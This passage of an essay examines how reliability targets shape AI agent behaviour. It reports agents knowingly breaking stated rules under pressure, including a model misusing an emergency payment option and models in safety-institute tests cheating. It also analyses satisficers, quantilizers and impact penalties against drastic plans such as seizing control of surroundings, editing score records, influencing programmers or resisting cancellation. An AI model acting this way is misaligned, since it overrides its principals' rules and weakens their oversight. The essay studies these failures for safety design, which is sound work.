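An agent may also misunderstand what it is allowed to do, but failure to notice the rule explains very few violations. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In the runs that an AI judge examined, 89% of the agents that broke such a rule had first written it down. One model, Gemma 4 12B, noted that an emergency payment option was only for payments the bank had returned, and then used it for a payment that lacked a signature. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol similarly raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

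A more plausible explanation is that agents understand a rule but wrongly think the user's request outranks it. This would explain why they kept the same rule so much better when the user stated it, and why the user's goal was the most common reason they gave for a violation. The judge found that agents mistook a reminder for permission in only 4 of the 91 violations in runs with a reminder. Half of the violations that appeared only under pressure came before any reminder, so the initial instructions were enough to prompt them. However, the reasons agents write down may not be what drives their choices.

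The remaining possibility is that an agent wants success to be as certain as possible. Such an agent would keep checking work that was almost certainly finished and give up other things of value for tiny improvements. Neither benchmark includes a situation where it could do either. This explanation also overlaps with the first, because training that rewards completion could create a preference for certainty.

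### Changing only the requested probability

An experiment to separate these explanations needs a task that the agent can probably complete within the rules. The two benchmarks vary how strongly the instructions emphasize completing the task, but neither varies a requested probability of success.

Suppose an agent must finish a calculation overnight. Each machine has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, and one working machine is enough. The agent may use three machines. A fourth belongs to another team, and a rule forbids using it. The agent knows all this, and the researchers change only one number in the request.

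| Requested probability | Machines needed | Possible within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | Yes |
| 99% | 2 | Yes |
| 99.9% | 3 | Yes |
| 99.99% | 4 | No |

An agent that treats the target as a threshold uses one, two and three machines in the first three versions. In the last version, it must either report that the target is out of reach or break the rule to raise the probability of success by 0.09 percentage points. If it takes the fourth machine only in that version, the strict target caused the violation. A probability maximizer that ignored the rule would take all four machines even when the user asked for only 90%. An agent trained only to finish the job has little reason to take the fourth machine in any version, since three are almost always enough.

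Two controls would help interpret the result. The first replaces the 99.99% target with a sentence that says the job is very important but gives no number. If this leads to as many violations, the agent is responding to urgency and not to the probability. In the second, the user repeats the rule. If the violations then disappear, the agent had probably misjudged the rule's authority.

The researchers would need about 430 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in violations from 5% to 10%. For much rarer violations, they would need the methods described earlier for estimating rare failures.

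## Ways to write a reliability requirement into an AI's objective

The effect of asking an AI for 99.99% reliability depends on how its objective uses the number. The AI could accept any plan that reaches 99.99%, look for the one that does so with the fewest resources, or ignore the number and make success as likely as possible. These rules can lead to very different behaviour even when the available plans are the same.

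For example, an AI might have four ways of doing one job. The costs include what the AI spends and losses to other people.

| Plan | Cost | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A: do the job | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| B: do it and check it | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| C: do it with backups and several checks | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| D: take control of the surroundings so that nothing can interfere | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |

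An AI that maximizes the probability of success picks D. With a budget of 100 it would pick C.

An AI that minimizes cost under a chance constraint picks A at 99%, B at 99.9%, and C at 99.99% or 99.999%. At 99.9999% it picks D, because C no longer qualifies. If there were another ordinary plan that cost 15 and failed one time in a million, the AI would pick that plan instead of D. The person setting the target may not know whether such a plan exists.

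Another option is to give failure a price and minimize the total expected cost. At a price of 1,000 per failure, the totals are 11 for A, 4 for B, 10.01 for C and just over 1,000 for D, so the AI picks B. It switches to C when the price exceeds about 7,000. D beats C only above

990 / (1/100,000 − 1/10,000,000) = 100 million

A six-nines target therefore implies a penalty for failure of at least 100 million. A designer who thinks a failure is about as bad as losing 1,000 is unlikely to enter a penalty of 100 million by mistake, but could easily add a nine to the target to be safe. Designers can also set penalties too high, for instance by entering a billion to mean "very bad".

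A bare threshold of 99% permits all four plans and gives no reason to prefer one over another.

### Thresholds and Armstrong's argument

Arbital describes the same problem with a threshold of 0.95. The rule allows the AI to paint the car in an ordinary way, but it also allows a plan with a 99.999999% chance of success.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer. His example is a satisficer that values every paperclip equally and accepts any situation in which it expects at least nine, so a 90% chance of having made ten is enough. If it can rewrite itself, it can reach this target by becoming a maximizer, since a maximizer expects at least as many paperclips as a satisficer does. This may also be simpler than working out a complicated plan. Armstrong concludes that, unless designers manage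 to ban such moves, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

This shows that the rule permits the change, not that it requires it. But a commenter on Armstrong's post described a case in which a satisficer has to change. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and get 10, for an expected total of 9. Sally can therefore reach her target only by becoming a maximizer.

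Other commenters replied that a satisficer would plan to refuse the 9 if it chose its whole strategy in advance. That removes the need for rewriting, but such a satisficer acts like a maximizer whenever only the best strategy reaches the target.

The disagreement is partly about what "satisficer" means. Armstrong's version puts the threshold on the expected number of paperclips, so it would accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is 10. A designer can instead cap the value of the paperclips at nine before calculating the expected value. The AI then rejects that gamble, but it maximizes a bounded quantity, like the robot with the cauldron, and picks D to make its nine paperclips more certain.

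Arbital calls satisficing "reflectively consistent" but not "reflectively stable", because a satisficer approves of building another satisficer but may equally approve of building a maximizer. It may also maximize when making smaller choices within a plan, since taking the highest-ranked option is often as easy as taking any good one. A threshold alone therefore doesn't keep the AI's methods mild.

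### What cost minimization adds

Minimizing cost gives the AI a reason to prefer A to D when both meet the reliability target. It also removes the reward for making a plan more reliable than the target requires.

But the AI can still choose a bad plan if the objective leaves out some of the costs. Suppose plan D costs 1,000 in total, of which the AI spends 2 and other people lose 998. If the objective counts only the AI's own spending, D becomes cheaper than B and C, and the AI picks it both under a 99.9% reliability target and when each failure is priced at 1,000. Here an ordinary target leads to a drastic plan. The supplier who banned customers from using extra oil made the same kind of choice.

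Delegation can open a similar gap. If writing a maximizer and giving it the job adds only 0.5 to the total the AI is minimizing, this option has the lowest total even at a 99% reliability target. The objective has to include the resources the new program uses and the damage it does. Arbital makes a similar point about people, who may build an AI because that takes less effort than doing the work themselves.

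A cost-minimizer also searches as hard for savings as a maximizer does for success. It will use anything that the designer forgot to price.

### Impact penalties

Since no list of costs is complete, a designer could penalize large changes of any kind. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, argue that a list of forbidden harms must keep growing as an AI becomes more powerful. A rule against killing people has to be followed by one against imprisoning them, then by one against making them unhappy. They propose a general penalty instead:

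U = u − μR

Here u is the value of the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how much the impact counts. The AI can get close to the upper limit of u without much difficulty, but R has no upper limit, so success can't compensate for an unlimited impact.

The AI measures its impact against a world in which it was never turned on. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it, so that such a world has some probability. One version of the impact measure R uses millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. An AI that took over the world would probably disturb many of these variables.

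Suppose success is worth 1 and plans A to D have impacts of 1, 2, 3 and 10,000. The AI does nothing if μ is above 0.99. As μ falls, it switches to A, then to B, and then to C at about 1 in 1,000. It picks D only when μ is below about 1 in a billion. A designer could start with a high penalty and lower it until the AI did useful work, and the AI would pick C over a millionfold range of penalties.

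This safety margin disappears if the measure misses D's impact. Arbital's *Low impact* lists several ways in which that could happen:

- The AI cures cancer and then causes other deaths, so that the overall death rate stays the same.
- Every action changes the weather eventually, so deliberately causing a hurricane adds nothing to the measured impact.
- Two AIs have the same job, and each counts its own impact as nearly zero because the other would have done the job anyway.
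- The AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything else as it would have been without the AI.

The last case is the most troubling because controlling the surroundings is a good way to keep them unchanged. The penalty could then favour D even if the AI's objective didn't reward making success more certain. Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal is guaranteed to prevent this only if R captures the changes that matter to people.

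### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how far an AI can depart from ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced, using the example of an AI that trades stocks without caring whether it causes a crash. It works as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a person doing the job, would choose each action.
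2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the best actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability.
4. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to its base probability.

If people doing the job choose A 60% of the time, B 30%, C 9.99% and D 0.01%, then with q = 0.1 and success as the utility, the best tenth of their choices is all of C and D. The quantilizer therefore picks D once in 1,000 times and C the rest of the time.

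| q | Chance of picking D | Average probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates people) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 159 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 101,000 |
| 0.0001 | Certain | 1 in 10 million |

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If harms are never negative, the expected harm therefore can't exceed 1/q times the expected harm people would have done, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. *When to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that no other rule that obeys the same cap gives more expected utility.

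The table also shows why q is difficult to choose. Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 cuts failures about 630-fold and makes D ten times as likely. Lowering it to 0.01 makes D ten times as likely again, for almost no benefit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q can seem to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also asks where a trusted base distribution would come from.

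The guarantee is only useful if the base distribution D does little harm on average. A tenfold increase in expected harm is acceptable if the harm is spilled paint, but not if an action sampled from D might kill everyone. *When to use quantilization* considers limits on harm unrealistic in general, because an AI's actions can have astronomical effects. It notes that even for fully general autonomous tasks, pure imitation (q = 1) is at least safe in theory.

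Repetition weakens the guarantee too. Over 1,000 jobs with q = 0.1, the AI picks D at least once with probability 63%, compared with 10% for people. If a single job takes ten decisions and the AI quantilizes each one separately, a particular sequence can be up to 10 billion times as likely as it is for people. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this multiplication, but in a complicated environment the number of plans grows too fast for an AI to search them all.

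Sources differ on whether a quantilizer would remain one. Arbital's article on mild optimization says that a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, isn't indifferent between staying as it is and rewriting itself as a maximizer. *Embedded Agency* says that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method in the agents it builds. Both claims can be true, because what a quantilizer builds depends on its base distribution. If people rarely build maximizers, a quantilizer rarely will either, but programmers often write optimizing software, and a base distribution drawn from their work would include it.

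A quantilizer's protection comes as much from its base distribution as from its random choice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) lists quantilizers with a uniform base distribution among the decision rules that tend to seek power. A uniform base distribution gives a drastic plan the same starting probability as an ordinary one.

Randomness helps when only a few options are bad. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states, for example because the agent can edit the records that determine its score. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a cut-off, and stays there. If one of 10,000 states is corrupt and rewards run from 0 to 1, the best cut-off is 0.99. If 100 states are above it, the agent ends up in the corrupt one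 at most 1% of the time, whereas an agent that maximizes observed reward might always go there.

### Aspiration-based agents

The methods described so far rank plans by how well they do. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that tries to make an expected result fall within a chosen range, called its aspiration. The research project SatisfIA explains the simplest version, in which the expected result must equal a single value. A satisficer has to reach at least its target, so it may still maximize, but this agent may maximize only if its target equals the maximum.

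The agent first calculates the highest and lowest expected results it could get from each situation. At each step it picks one action that would give more than its aspiration and one that would give less, and chooses between them with probabilities that make the average equal the aspiration. It then adjusts its aspiration to the new situation and repeats the process.

In SatisfIA's example, an agent buys apples at a market in packs of three. It can walk there, which always works, or take public transport, which has a two-thirds chance of getting it there in time. If its aspiration is four apples, it could walk and buy one pack two thirds of the time and two packs otherwise. It could also take public transport and buy two packs whenever it arrives in time. Both methods average exactly four apples, but the second leaves it with none a third of the time.

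Dima and colleagues prove that the method guarantees the right average if the agent's model of the world is correct and the aspiration is feasible. Their proof covers environments with finitely many states, in which the agent can see the current state and never returns to an earlier one. The computation time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions, so the method is much faster than searching every plan.

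Meeting a target on average doesn't by itself make the agent safe. SatisfIA gives the example of restoring the climate to its pre-industrial temperature, where a crude version of the method could randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. With the four plans, an agent with a target success probability of exactly 99.5% can mix A and B, but it can also choose D 99.5% of the time and do nothing otherwise.

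Many plans can meet an aspiration, whereas a maximizer usually has only one best plan. SatisfIA uses this freedom to choose safer plans, such as those that are less extreme or change less. Protection against D then comes from these extra criteria, which SatisfIA is still developing. An aspiration can also cover several quantities, including cost, but a cap on average cost still permits D if the agent picks it rarely enough.

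SatisfIA also calls for people to write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from anything the AI learns. This excludes designs in which a single trained network makes the decisions, such as most current language-model agents.

### Success targets and harm limits

All these rules are meant to stop an AI from overdoing a task. Which way a stricter probability requirement pushes the AI also depends on whether the requirement applies to success or to harm.

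Suppose the probability of causing a serious accident is 1 in a billion for plan A, 1 in 100 million for B, 1 in a million for C and 1 in 10 for D. A harm limit of 1 in 100,000 excludes only D. Tightening it to 1 in 10 million also excludes C, and a limit of 1 in 10 billion excludes all four, so the AI can only do nothing. Raising a success target shifts the AI's choice the other way, from A towards D. No plan satisfies both a 99.999% success target and a harm limit of 1 in 10 million.

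A very strict harm limit can leave an AI unable to act, like the robot in the crowd, but it gives the AI no reason to gather resources, provided the limit covers only harm the AI causes. Suppose a town has a 1 in 10 chance per year of a fatal traffic accident without a delivery robot, and the robot's driving adds 1 in 10 million. If the robot's limit is 1 in a million and covers only accidents it causes, it can meet the limit whether it makes deliveries or stays parked.

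If the limit covers every fatal accident in the town, the robot violates it even by staying parked. To cut the risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million, it has to prevent other people's accidents, and closing all the roads may be the only plan that is reliable enough. The harm limit then acts as a success target for making the town safe, which pushes the robot towards something like plan D.

A less obvious version arises when a limit covers everything the AI will ever do, because the AI can then lower its total by controlling its own future. Arbital's *Low impact* suggests that an AI minimizing its impact across several tasks might set up weather control during the first one, so that its later actions disturb the weather less. It might also influence its programmers to give it lower-impact tasks. Limiting the harm from each task separately reduces this incentive, though the risks from many tasks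 can still add up to a large total.

A requirement that leaves out harms the AI fails to prevent can allow dangerous inaction. The car that broke down on the motorway could satisfy a limit on harm from moving by staying where it is until another vehicle hits it. An AI that runs a ventilator has to keep the patient breathing, so its requirement is a success target, and it needs a separate rule about the means it may use.

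### Training and certifying AI under probabilistic constraints

Recent work applies probabilistic constraints to language models, mostly to limit harm. A common starting point is Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score an answer's helpfulness and another to score its harmfulness. It then maximizes average helpfulness while capping average harmfulness.

Averages can hide rare, severe failures. *BCPPO* (2026) trained agents on simulated control tasks with a similar cap, and 18 of its 175 final policies met the budget on average but exceeded it on conditional value at risk (CVaR). To address this problem, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the trained model's whole distribution of harm scores with a reference model's, aiming to make the trained model no more likely than the reference to exceed any given level of harm.

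Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a chance constraint directly. They continue training a model on a new task and require that at most 5% of a set of safety examples get noticeably worse, meaning that the model's probability of giving the safe answer falls by more than about 10% relative to its starting value. When a training step would break the constraint, the method makes the smallest correction needed to satisfy it.

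They tested the method by training models on data in which half the examples were harmful. The table shows results for Qwen-3.5-4B on sentiment classification and school mathematics. SafeLoRA patches the model after training. The harmful share is the fraction of 700 dangerous prompts for which a classifier flagged the answer.

| Model | Harmful share, sentiment | Accuracy, sentiment | Harmful share, maths | Accuracy, maths |
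|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before task training | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary training | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeLoRA | 36.3% | 95.2% | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| Chance constraint | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The constraint prevented almost all the damage to safety. It reduced accuracy only slightly on the easy task, but by more than half on the hard one. The 5% refers to examples that get worse than before, so it doesn't mean that the model is safe 95% of the time. The starting model already gave harmful answers to about a third of the dangerous prompts.

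Like a CVaR constraint, the method replaces the count of failures with an upper bound. With the settings Entesari and Fazlyab chose, the constraint caps the average worsening at 0.005, counting improved examples as zero. They therefore still constrain an average, but strictly enough to imply the 5% limit. Training enforces the cap only approximately, because each step uses a small sample of the safety examples.

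*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a test to Safe RLHF. The method trains a candidate model under a deliberately pessimistic limit, then checks it on held-out data. If an upper confidence bound on average harmfulness is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

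In 30 runs with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. This puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at 9.5%, just low enough to support the claim that the rate is at most 10%. But "unsafe" here means too harmful on average, so a model can pass and still give some terrible answers. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the ones in the test.

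In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) check a model's answer as the model writes it. A second model reviews each completed claim, and the system regenerates any that it flags. They also calculate an upper bound on the risk of unsafe output and select settings that should keep the risk below 10%. In tests with prompts designed to defeat the model's safety training, the risk stayed below 10% at every selected setting.

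The basic version of this method resembles a quantilizer. It removes flagged answers from the model's ordinary output. If half of the ordinary answers pass, no remaining answer becomes more than twice as likely, including any dangerous answer the checker misses. The certified 10% is the checker's own estimate of risk, so the checker's mistakes can make it wrong.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims for safety with probability 1 by giving text generation a safety cost separate from its task cost. Even meeting that target wouldn't rule out harms that the safety cost doesn't measure.

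Modest reliability targets are easier to certify by testing. *Lumos* (2025) certifies statements such as "safe with probability at least 0.99" by sampling prompts from a specified distribution. About 300 safe answers in a row would support that statement with 95% confidence, while a target of 0.999999 would require about three million.

Agents that take many steps are harder to certify than single answers. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step depends on the earlier ones, which violates the independence assumption behind standard bounds. Developers also must re-estimate the probabilities whenever they replace the underlying model. If several safety layers use the same model, one fault can disable them all. The paper says that assuming independence then makes the bounds too pessimistic. This is true if the system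 needs every layer to work, but if the layers back one another up, as the pumps did, the bounds are too optimistic.

Most of these studies use allowances between 1% and 10%, far from the levels at which only a plan like D would qualify. They also limit harmful output, and a model can meet such a limit by refusing to answer or by learning nothing, as nearly happened with SafeLoRA in mathematics. They therefore give little evidence of how an AI would respond to an extreme success target.

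### What a specification has to state

The person writing the requirement first has to state the period it covers. Plan C meets a target of 99.999% for one job. If the target applies to 1,000 jobs together, each job's chance of failure can be no more than 1 in 100 million, and even Plan D isn't reliable enough.

A reliability requirement should also account for the severity of each kind of failure. A late result and a destroyed laboratory shouldn't share one limit on the probability of failure, because the optimal plan may use the entire limit on the risk of destroying the laboratory. Separate limits prevent this, as do penalties that reflect the damage from each failure.

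A specification also needs to define which actions the AI may take, whatever the probability of success. For the four plans, this means excluding D explicitly instead of hoping that it will always be too expensive. The exclusion has to cover programs that the AI builds or hires, and changes to the records that determine its score. The specification should also rank these rules above the target, a ranking that the agents in Lee and colleagues' tests often seem to have misjudged.

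The costs should include losses to other people and anything spent by programs that the AI creates. The owner's decision to cancel the job should not count as a failure, or the AI will have a reason to prevent it.

Finally, the developer has to specify what the AI does if no permitted plan meets the target. If someone asks for 99.9999% and D is forbidden, the AI could report that C reaches 99.999% and let that person decide. Falling back on the plan most likely to succeed would be a mistake unless the ban on D still applied. Chittepu and colleagues can treat "No Solution Found" as safe because the developer still has the old model. But if an AI driving a broken-down car finds no acceptable plan, the car is still in the motorway lane, so the specification has to include a fallback action, such as rolling to the shoulder.
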